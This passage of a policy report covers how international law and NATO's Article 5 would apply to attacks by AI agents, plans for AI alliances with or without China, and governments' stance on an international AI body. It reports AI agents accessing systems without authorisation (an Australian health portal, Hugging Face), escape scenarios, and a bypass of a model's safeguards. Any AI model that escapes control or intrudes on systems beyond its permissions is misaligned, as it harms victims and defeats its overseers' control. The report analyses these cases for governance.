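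An attack by AI agents might leave very little time between the first warning and the damage. Self-defence can cover an imminent attack, but Schmitt and Pakkam find two views of what "imminent" means. The older view depends on how soon the attack will come. Under the newer view, which Australia holds, a state may act once an enemy is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. Australia argues that a cyber attack can begin in a split second, so a victim cannot be expected to wait for it. The African Union's members call the question controversial and favour a restrictive reading of the UN Charter. Even Australia's view requires a committed attacker, so it would not cover a model that might one day escape its developer's control.

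### NATO's refusal to name a threshold

On 17 September 2026, NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, said, "We will never talk about what exactly is triggering Article 5" (Anderson Morris, *Putin is 'clear-eyed' on what would activate Article 5*). His remark followed a series of suspected Russian attacks in Europe, including an attempted drone attack on a German airport. Rutte said the ambiguity would remain, but the Russians were "clear-eyed" about what would trigger the article. He also said NATO could respond below the Article 5 threshold, sometimes in secret, and cited its operation to protect undersea cables in the Baltic as an example.

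According to LondonLovesBusiness' *NATO chief refuses to reveal what would trigger Article 5*, the main argument for ambiguity is that an adversary who knew the threshold could work out how far to go without provoking a response. Ambiguity also leaves the allies free to judge each case on its facts. Reuters (2026) reported in March that Iran had fired a ballistic missile towards Turkey, and the allies did not invoke Article 5. If they had promised to invoke it for any missile, they would have had to break that promise or escalate a conflict that most of them wanted to avoid.

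Kumar and colleagues argue for precise thresholds, including rules for adding incidents together. They fear that allies will otherwise interpret similar attacks differently and that adversaries will exploit the inconsistency to test NATO's resolve. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, warns that Russia could present its attacks as accidents to persuade Europeans that Article 5 is "more theoretical than practical".

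Rutte's two claims are hard to reconcile. If Moscow already knows the threshold, keeping it secret achieves little, and if Moscow does not know, it might cross the threshold by mistake. The allies could reduce that risk by jointly publishing examples of attacks that would certainly meet the threshold, without specifying exactly where it lies.

Ambiguity can deter an adversary who weighs the risk of retaliation, but it is much less useful against accidents with AI, because a company that loses control of a system has not weighed that risk. AI also makes the reverse of Tusk's scenario possible, in which the allies mistake a real accident for a disguised attack.

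### A state orders the attack

Suppose a foreign intelligence service tells AI agents to shut down Poland's power grid in January, and several hundred people die in unheated homes and hospitals. The deaths would probably make this an armed attack. The foreign state would be responsible because the intelligence service is one of its organs, even if no officer chose the individual targets. Poland could ask its allies for help, and they could lawfully use force if milder measures would not stop the attack.

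The case is harder if the service ordered the agents only to spy, but they damaged the grid. The state would probably still be responsible, since states answer even for officials who exceed their orders. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that an operation could be an armed attack even if the attacker did not intend the damage, but they expected the victim to struggle to show that force was necessary. If the foreign government promptly switched the agents off and offered compensation, Poland would have little need for force.

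Much of the difficulty would exist without AI. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers argue that many legal problems that people blame on AI come from vague rules or the nature of cyberspace. They were writing about the law that applies during armed conflict, but attribution was also difficult long before hackers had AI agents.

### A criminal group runs the attack

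Suppose a gang uses AI agents to encrypt hospital records in six allied countries, and patients die. A government that ordered the operation would be responsible, just as if its own intelligence service had done it. If a government merely tolerated the gang, the Nicaragua judgment suggests that it would not itself have committed an armed attack.

If the gang acted alone, the allies' legal disagreement could stop them from invoking Article 5, because the decision requires consensus. Germany and Denmark could support invoking it, but France would have to depart from its stated position. France has acknowledged that state practice may shift towards the wider view. AI could hasten that shift by letting small groups do damage that only states could do before.

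Even if the law allowed force, it would often be the wrong response. The gang might rent servers in several countries, some of them NATO members, and local police could seize the machines. Some governments, including the United States, claim a right to use force on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop a private attacker, but Brazil rejects that claim. On either view, the victim has no reason to use force if the state cooperates and shuts the servers down.

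### A company's system acts without authorisation

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health portal. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Neither incident met the conditions of Article 5, which include an attack from abroad. The allies made that condition explicit when they invoked the article in 2001.

| Condition | Australian health portal | Hugging Face |
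|---|---|---|
| Harm on the scale of an armed attack | Not met: no known deaths or physical destruction | Not met: no known deaths or physical destruction |
| A victim that the treaty protects | Not met: Australia is not a NATO member | Met: the company is based in the United States |
| An attack from abroad | Met: the agent belonged to an American company | Not met: both companies are based in the United States |
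| A state or armed group behind the attack | Not met: no evidence that either was involved | Not met: no evidence that either was involved |
| No adequate alternative to force | Not met: OpenAI could stop its own agent | Not met: OpenAI could stop its own agents |

The UN Charter's ban on force would not cover these intrusions either. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 17* explains that the ban applies between states, so private conduct can breach it only if a state is responsible for that conduct.

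More serious damage would not remove the other obstacles. Suppose an American company's agents had escaped a test and shut down hospitals in Germany, killing patients. The harm might reach the scale of an armed attack, but the company's home state would be Germany's most powerful ally. Germany would have no reason to attack a data centre in Virginia if the American government could get the agents switched off. Article 1 of the treaty also commits the allies to settle their disputes peacefully, and the United States could block any decision to invoke Article 5.

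There would also be no hostile government to deter. Fines, liability for damage and the loss of a licence would do more than a military alliance could to make a careless company take precautions.

### Preventing harm from one's own territory

The home government may still have duties to the victim, even if the company's act was not the government's own. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed more than forty British sailors, because it found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The Court did not need to decide who had laid them.

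A dispute between Canada and the United States is an even closer parallel. Fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, limited its emissions and required instruments to monitor them. The two countries were on friendly terms and settled the matter without any suggestion that Canada had attacked the United States.

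Brazil takes a similar approach to cyber attacks by private groups. In its view, the state where the attackers operate should act in good faith, and within its capabilities, to stop them and hold them to account. A state that fails to do so may be breaking international law, but the victim can seek a remedy only by peaceful means.

It is less clear how much this duty requires for software. A UN group of government experts included it among voluntary norms in 2015, and some states deny that it binds them in cyberspace. The Tallinn Manual treats it as binding, but most of its experts thought a state must act only once it knows about the harmful activity and need not monitor networks in advance. AI agents might do their damage before the government knew about it. An AI agreement could address this by requiring governments to make developers contain and monitor agents during tests, much as the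 Trail tribunal required continuous measurements at the smelter.

Schmitt and Pakkam list several responses for a victim that cannot claim self-defence. It can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as banning the company's products. If the home state has broken a duty, the victim may take countermeasures, which would normally be unlawful but stop short of force. If no state is at fault, a victim facing grave and imminent danger can sometimes plead necessity, for example to justify entering a foreign server to switch off a runaway agent. Courts accept this plea only in exceptional circumstances, but it suits accidents with AI better than self-defence does, because the victim does not have to prove that anyone was responsible.

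### Consultation and notification

Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty would let allies discuss an incident without calling it an attack. The Moscow Times' *NATO Meets to Solidify Deterrence Against Russian Aggression as Tensions Rise* (2025) reports that Russian drone and aircraft incursions in Poland and Estonia led to emergency meetings under that article. After an accident with an American AI system, Germany could ask for a similar meeting, share its technical evidence and press the United States to have the system suspended. Australia could not invoke Article 4 because it is not a NATO member.

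A duty to report incidents could include countries outside NATO. The Soviet Union waited two days to announce the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. By September, states had adopted a convention that requires a government to notify countries that a radioactive release may affect, and to give the release's time, location and nature. An AI equivalent could require companies to tell their government as soon as they learn that an AI agent has entered a foreign system without permission. Their government would then have to tell the victim's government.

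Such a rule would need a published threshold, which Article 5 does not have, so that companies know when to report. If the threshold were any unauthorised access to a foreign government's systems, it would cover the Australian incident but not the one at Hugging Face. A prompt report would help the victim stop the intrusion and avoid retaliating against the wrong country. But a hostile state could report a deliberate attack as an accident, so the victim would need access to the company's logs to check the report.

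## Should an AI alliance include rivals or only allies?

Governments that wanted an alliance for advanced AI could use NATO, which already has members and rules, or found a new alliance and decide whom to admit. The hardest decision would be whether to include China. One proposal is a partnership in which the United States and its allies build frontier AI together. Another is a coalition in which the United States and China jointly prevent superintelligence. A third is for other countries to build frontier AI without the United States or China.

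### A partnership of American allies

Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would carry out frontier training runs for the American government, its allies and Western AI companies. He would invite liberal democracies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several EU countries, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI.

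Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better model than CERN for this kind of plan, which is often called a "CERN for AI", because rival states can safely share a particle accelerator but not a technology with major military uses. The United States led the F-35 programme, and its allies joined at one of three levels. The levels differed in how much a country paid, how much technology it received, whether its companies could bid for contracts, and how early it got its aircraft. Belfield concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

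The main reason to share a project is cost. If past trends continue, a frontier training run could cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster behind it about ten times as much. Only a few companies, a very rich government or a group of governments could pay for that. Belfield compares these three options on seven properties and ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He thinks a purely national project would be more secure, and that either alternative would be easier to start. These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an open debate.

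His best argument is that an American president could secretly use a purely national system against political opponents at home or in a surprise attack on another country. Such use would be much harder to hide from a dozen governments and several companies that were paying for the project.

The allies also have things the United States needs, including essential parts of the chip supply chain and, in Canada, France and Scandinavia, cheap electricity. If Washington shut its allies out, they could combine these resources in a project of their own. Belfield thinks this threat gives them limited leverage, since the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China.

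The partnership would begin with a pilot in which members order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster, probably in the United States, and train one model. Every year or two they would decide whether to pay for a larger cluster. If the project went well, manufacturers would sell their newest chips to it first, or perhaps only to it. Private developers could then join the project or build smaller models, so governments would not need to ban private frontier training.

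Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a looser arrangement on 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's report that they asked for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wanted its members to have structured access to frontier models, trade chips and critical components without China, and work together on intelligence and the risks of cyber attacks and bioterrorism. *New global order* (Axios, 2026) quotes Hassabis asking for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Altman, who also attended, called for the international forum on testing that he promoted again in July.

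Canadian prime minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that French president Emmanuel Macron promised a platform where democracies would define standards, and that G7 ministers planned to work on it in September. Nobody made a binding commitment at the lunch. The proposal was also narrower than Belfield's, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would each keep training their own models.

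### What members would receive

Members of Belfield's partnership could use the trained model over the internet while the partnership kept the weights, or a licensed company or agency in each country could hold a copy, adapt it and sell access to it. Belfield compares the licensed copies to fuel that a central uranium enrichment plant ships to power stations under the IAEA's supervision. Members could also buy the partnership's older chips once it moved to the next generation.

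In return, the allies would pay part of the cost and accept American leadership. Belfield considers giving every state a vote, or weighting votes by contribution as the International Monetary Fund does, but expects the United States to reject any rule that could cause gridlock or let others outvote it. The allies would more likely have a right to be consulted, and could leave. They would have less power than they do in NATO, where each ally can block a decision.

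The Évian proposal offers a similar reward. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said after the lunch that common standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. G7 leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The partners could be countries or companies, according to a source cited in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The distinction matters to governments because, if Washington approved companies one at a time, a French bank might get a model that the French health service could not use.

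Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told POLITICO that owning and enforcing the standards is a way to become "unassailable" in other countries. He competes with American companies, so he has a reason to worry about rules that favour them. But a government that made its access depend on American standards would find it hard to adopt stricter ones later.

The strongest case for an allied group is that it could start soon. It needs no agreement with China, its members already share secrets, and it offers them something most cannot make themselves.

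### A coalition with China

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), an essay by the team that drafted a treaty banning superintelligence, compares that treaty with military alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta put their rivalry aside to fight Persia. Britain and France fought Russia together in the Crimean War, 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars ended. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, treated the Soviet Union as a partner as soon as Germany invaded it.

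These governments worked with a rival because they feared something else more. MIRI considers superintelligence at least as serious a threat as the Nazis, since it could destroy both the United States and China. If both governments came to believe that, their reasons for distrusting each other would matter much less.

MIRI contrasts such coalitions with NATO, which exists to deter threats rather than defeat them. Deterrence works on those who fear the consequences, but MIRI expects some states or companies to be so attracted by the promise of wealth and power that no threat would stop them from trying to build superintelligence. The coalition would therefore have to make it impossible for anyone, including its own members, to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. MIRI justifies the expense by comparison with the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40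 percent of its annual economic output. MIRI expects a halt to AI to cost far less.

Wartime allies also plan for what comes after the war, as the Allies did when they designed a new financial system at Bretton Woods while still fighting. MIRI likewise sees the halt as a way to gain time for research, after which the halt could end. This is one reason MIRI prefers the coalition analogy to the non-proliferation one, since non-proliferation tends to preserve the existing order.

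MIRI admits that a critic could reasonably deny that the threat is clear, external or possible to defeat. It expects the danger to become clearer, and suggests that people could think of a data centre full of highly intelligent systems as a hostile foreign country. But such a data centre would belong to a company in one of the coalition's own member states, and that state's government might see it as a national asset until it became dangerous.

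The timing is also different. German troops were already in the Soviet Union when Churchill offered his help. In the summer of 1939, when the danger still lay ahead, Britain and France tried to negotiate an alliance with the Soviet Union and failed, and Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead. A coalition against superintelligence would have to form at that earlier stage, because it might be too late once the system attacked. MIRI finds it plausible that, even then, either the United States or China would be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, the other would be unsure enough to hesitate, and some other states and companies would be openly hostile to a halt.

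Anyone who thinks developers cannot control superintelligence still has a strong reason to want China included, because an alliance that restrains only one of the two leading powers leaves much of the danger in place.

### Joint development without the two leading powers

Other countries might not want to depend on the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a memo published by a research group at Oxford, proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries with considerable AI skills and infrastructure but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, withhold its best models or cut off the service. But if they avoid those systems, they may fall behind in industry, science and defence.

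The United States has far more AI computing power than China or the other G7 countries. In October 2025, the clusters in Epoch AI's data were equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. Abecassis and colleagues expect planned European sites to help. The EU wants five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues also project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster $20.6 billion, though they warn that these estimates are unreliable. Several rich countries could afford that together, but a laboratory has to pay for many runs and experiments. Announced spending on OpenAI's Stargate project alone is more than $100 billion a year.

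Abecassis and colleagues do not think the partnership would have to match such sums. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money. The partnership could concentrate on better algorithms and on reliable systems for industries that cannot tolerate mistakes, and its members could share the cost of cleaning and labelling data. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences to use the results. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to appointed managers, to avoid long searches for consensus.

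The partnership would also need researchers. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left home long ago for American laboratories, so it counts researchers the partnership might try to recruit rather than those it already has.

Its members would still need American chips, and the memo assumes they could keep buying them. An American government that wanted to stop the project could block the exports.

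Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, expects Washington to use trade and military cooperation as pressure too. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join while they depend on American security guarantees. Washington could also tempt individual members to leave by offering them data centres and exemptions from export controls. He therefore proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance. Leicht is usually sceptical of such projects, and acknowledges that some readers will take his plan as proof that it could never work.

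Even a project that failed to reach the frontier could leave its members with better infrastructure and more skilled researchers. If it succeeded, they would have a model that no outside government could switch off, which neither of the other plans can provide.

| | Allied partnership | Coalition with China | Middle-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To build frontier AI and share access to it | To prevent superintelligence | To build frontier AI independently |
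| Members | The United States and democratic allies | The United States, China and other states | Countries such as the EU's members, Canada and Australia |
| Main benefit to members | Access to leading models and chips | Assurance that rivals have stopped too | Access that outsiders cannot withdraw |
| Who decides | Mainly the United States | At first, the United States and China | The members, through appointed managers |
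| What it depends on | American reliability | Shared fear and good verification | A continued supply of American chips |

### Would excluding China speed up a race?

Excluding China could make its government rush to develop advanced AI, for fear of what the allies might do with overwhelming power. Belfield says a country that cannot win the race has three options: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten measures such as cyber attacks, blockades or military strikes.

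He replies that a clear lead would let the allies slow down and spend more time on security and testing. But they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they lead by six months and spend eight months on tests that China skips, China overtakes them.

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate China's delay at six months. The computing figures suggest it could be longer. The United States and the other G7 countries together have about five times China's recorded capacity. If better algorithms make training three times more efficient each year, Chinese developers could match the allies' present best result on their existing chips after

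log 5 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.5 years

This assumes that both sides use the same share of their chips for a single run and that Chinese developers have equally good algorithms. On either estimate, the lead would allow months of extra caution, but Scher and colleagues think safety research may need decades.

Belfield's argument also depends on the allies merging their projects. Under the Évian proposal, the American companies would keep competing with each other, so a lead over China would not remove the pressure to cut corners. Some people at the lunch were thinking more about winning than about caution. Victor Riparbelli, the head of the British company Synthesia, told POLITICO that the G7 and its allies must ensure "that we win in the AI race".

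A coalition with China would end the race if both sides kept to it, while a middle-power partnership would probably intensify the race by adding another developer. The partnership would also create another place from which a dangerous model could escape or leak. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would make other laboratories more careful, because they all compete for the same researchers. That might happen, but the partnership would start late and be under pressure to catch up quickly.

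### Could rivals trust one another?

The wartime allies never trusted each other very much. The Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, while fighting on the same side. One of its best sources was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who came to the project from Britain. Belfield thinks a similar risk of theft rules out Chinese membership of his partnership, but the Fuchs case shows that secrets can also leak through an ally's scientists.

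MIRI's coalition would give spies less to steal because its members would not be building a shared model. But while none of the wartime Allies could hope to profit from a German victory, a state that secretly kept working on superintelligence might hope to dominate everyone else. A government that shared MIRI's fears would not be tempted, since it would expect to die along with its rivals, but one with doubts might be. The coalition would therefore need inspections as thorough as those of any other treaty, and would have the same trouble finding small hidden sites.

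Belfield would keep China outside the project but try to reassure it. The partnership's members would have to tell each other when a training run was due, how long it would last, and how much compute and what data it would use. They could share some of this with China, along with edited versions of their safety tests, and might later allow inspections like those under the START treaties. A group of allies could therefore build AI together and still negotiate limits with a rival. But if the same group denied China chips to keep it away from the frontier, China would have little reason to cooperate and might see the offer much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

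### Can allies rely on Washington?

Five days before the lunch in Évian, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and is for general use, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected organisations. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

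Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find, though it had a commercial interest in playing the problem down. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

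The partial release in late June was limited to American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government relaxed the controls on 30 June and that Fable returned worldwide. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. Foreign customers had lost access for nearly three weeks, and could lose it again because the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

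The policy scholar Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States uses AI as a weapon against its traditional allies. Leicht thinks officials hardly considered the allies. In his view, they were worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because these were the strongest tool available at short notice. His explanation is more troubling for an ally, because a government can try to negotiate over a restriction aimed at it but can do little to prevent one that has nothing to do with its own behaviour.

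There are also reasons to think Washington will be more careful. Macron pointed out that nobody will pay for American models if they might stop working at any time. The government reversed its order within weeks. Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries through Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. American companies want foreign customers, and the United States needs its allies' chip industries.

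The allies have mostly tried to keep their options open. The EU avoided a public quarrel and kept negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos. In the last week of June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American industry where they could and "build around what we can't".

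The dispute was still unsettled when NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that European allies had pressed for access to Mythos, but that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said NATO had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced. The summit's declaration did not mention the disagreement, but the allies may still have been dissatisfied, since one of their main unspoken aims, according to ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026), was to avoid a public argument with the United States.

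RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that attention to frontier AI may distract governments from basic security measures, such as secure logins and defences against phishing. An ally can improve these without access to the best models or permission from the US government.

The allies could ask for a written agreement requiring the United States to give notice, reasons and a right of appeal before cutting off anyone's access. This would have helped in June, when foreign users had no warning. But an ally without its own copy of the model would still depend on the United States to honour the agreement.

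## Which governments would accept an international AI body?

A government may support international talks about AI but refuse common rules, or accept common rules but refuse to let foreign inspectors check compliance. Many governments now support talks and shared testing standards, but none appears to have offered to let international inspectors into its frontier laboratories or data centres.

### The call of September 2026

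The clearest official support for a new body came on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the time the Dutch government published the text a day later, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026).

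Under the statement's proposals, companies would accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would also "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

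Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, but the statement calls for something weaker. The IAEA sends its own inspectors, whereas a body that "enables" verification might only develop methods for governments to use on each other. Some press accounts missed this difference, including cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, which described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out inspections. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The statement also doesn't specify what states should do once they have been convened.

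Most of the signatories would give up little, because they have no frontier laboratory to inspect. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. The signatures of the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands are more informative than the rest, because the UAE imports AI chips on a large scale and could face inspections itself, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture chips.

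The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. Russia was not among the first signatories either, so none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed at the start. Governments that did not sign do not necessarily oppose the idea, and several have plans of their own.

### The United States

President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI when world leaders met at the UN in September, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement by the head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has since said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He called the technology "almost completely good", but added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we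 have to watch it".

At home, he relies on promises from technology companies. On 29 September, he and six of them signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

Washington wants to control AI itself rather than share that power with an international body. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, and it later obtained the company's promise to let federal authorities test future ones.

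Trump also said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he enforces this, other governments will have fewer American-owned sites on their territory to open to inspectors, so an agency without American consent could inspect even less frontier AI development.

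American policy could change after an election. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and the Republicans suffered setbacks in the November midterm elections. But Ansari's position is not necessarily her party's, and a treaty would still need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

### China

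China has supported an international AI institution in principle for longer than most of the September signatories have. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed discussions within the UN on an institution to govern AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Both proposals emphasise help for poorer countries and equal rights to develop AI, and neither offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories.

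China's reasons for not signing the September call are unknown, but being second to the United States in AI is probably a factor. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that three-way nuclear arms talks would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A freeze on AI chips would likewise preserve the American lead. China might find a cap on training easier to accept, since it would stop both countries at the same point.

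### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

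Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would be the beginning of a common standard, though neither country has promised to adopt the other's methods.

The incident channel will need a rule for when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. If the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health portal in June had entered a Chinese one instead, Washington would have had to warn Beijing under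 Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's.

Chan's rule would spare both governments many minor reports, but it could leave out the intrusions most easily mistaken for espionage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

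Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The White House did put in writing a much narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

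Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the limited results of September. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more comfortable with talks because he is confident in the American lead. That confidence also gives Trump less reason to accept limits.

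The dispute over chips continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Britain, France and Japan

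France won support from governments and companies for a separate appeal on 9 November. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed a common text. Under it, developers would disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations would cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

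In the discussion, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Her position would fit a network of national testing institutes better than a single inspectorate.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also took part. He wants to broker a global AI agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. The G20 is a sensible place to look for a deal because it includes all six major absentees from the September call. But its leaders act by consensus, their declarations are not binding, and only five of its nineteen member countries were among the first to sign in September. Burnham could probably get further with common testing methods than with an inspectorate that Trump would have to approve. He has offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security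 Institute for this testing work.

| Government | Talks and incident reports | Common testing standards | International inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the September call | Want governments to share reports of serious incidents | Want coordinated standards and mandatory tests before release | Would explore a body that could "enable verification" |
| United States | Is setting up a channel with China | Plans to exchange testing practices with China; relies on a voluntary accord at home | Rejects any international scheme |
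| China | Is setting up a channel with the United States | Plans to exchange testing practices with the United States | Supports UN talks on an institution, but has made no known offer of access |
| France | Supports better incident reporting | Supports independent evaluation under a voluntary text | Left it out of its November appeal |
| Britain | Supports cooperation on risks | Wants to advance international standards through the G20 | Has announced no plan for it |
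| Japan | Wants more exchanges between countries | Supports exchanges on risk assessment, but accepts different national approaches | Has announced no plan for it |

### What the UN can already do

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individual experts and do not represent their governments. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and write a yearly report that should inform policy without prescribing it. Their mandate excludes military AI.

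The panel cannot enter a laboratory, demand a company's data, impose a compute threshold or find a state in breach. Guterres has invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to its work, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, so some of its best evidence will depend on what those experts are allowed to share. The panel can still warn governments, and on the day Finland and Norway launched their call, it said that current safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the break-in at Hugging Face.

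When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its modest scientific panel on AI in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote shows that most states will accept a common scientific assessment, which does not require them to reveal secrets.

The Security Council has far more power, since it can impose duties on every state. On 23 September it heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue. Two months earlier, agents from Altman's company had broken into Delangue's company, Hugging Face. Aguirre reports that all three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Their briefing placed no duty on any state, and a permanent member could veto any resolution that did.

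### Do governments agree about the danger?

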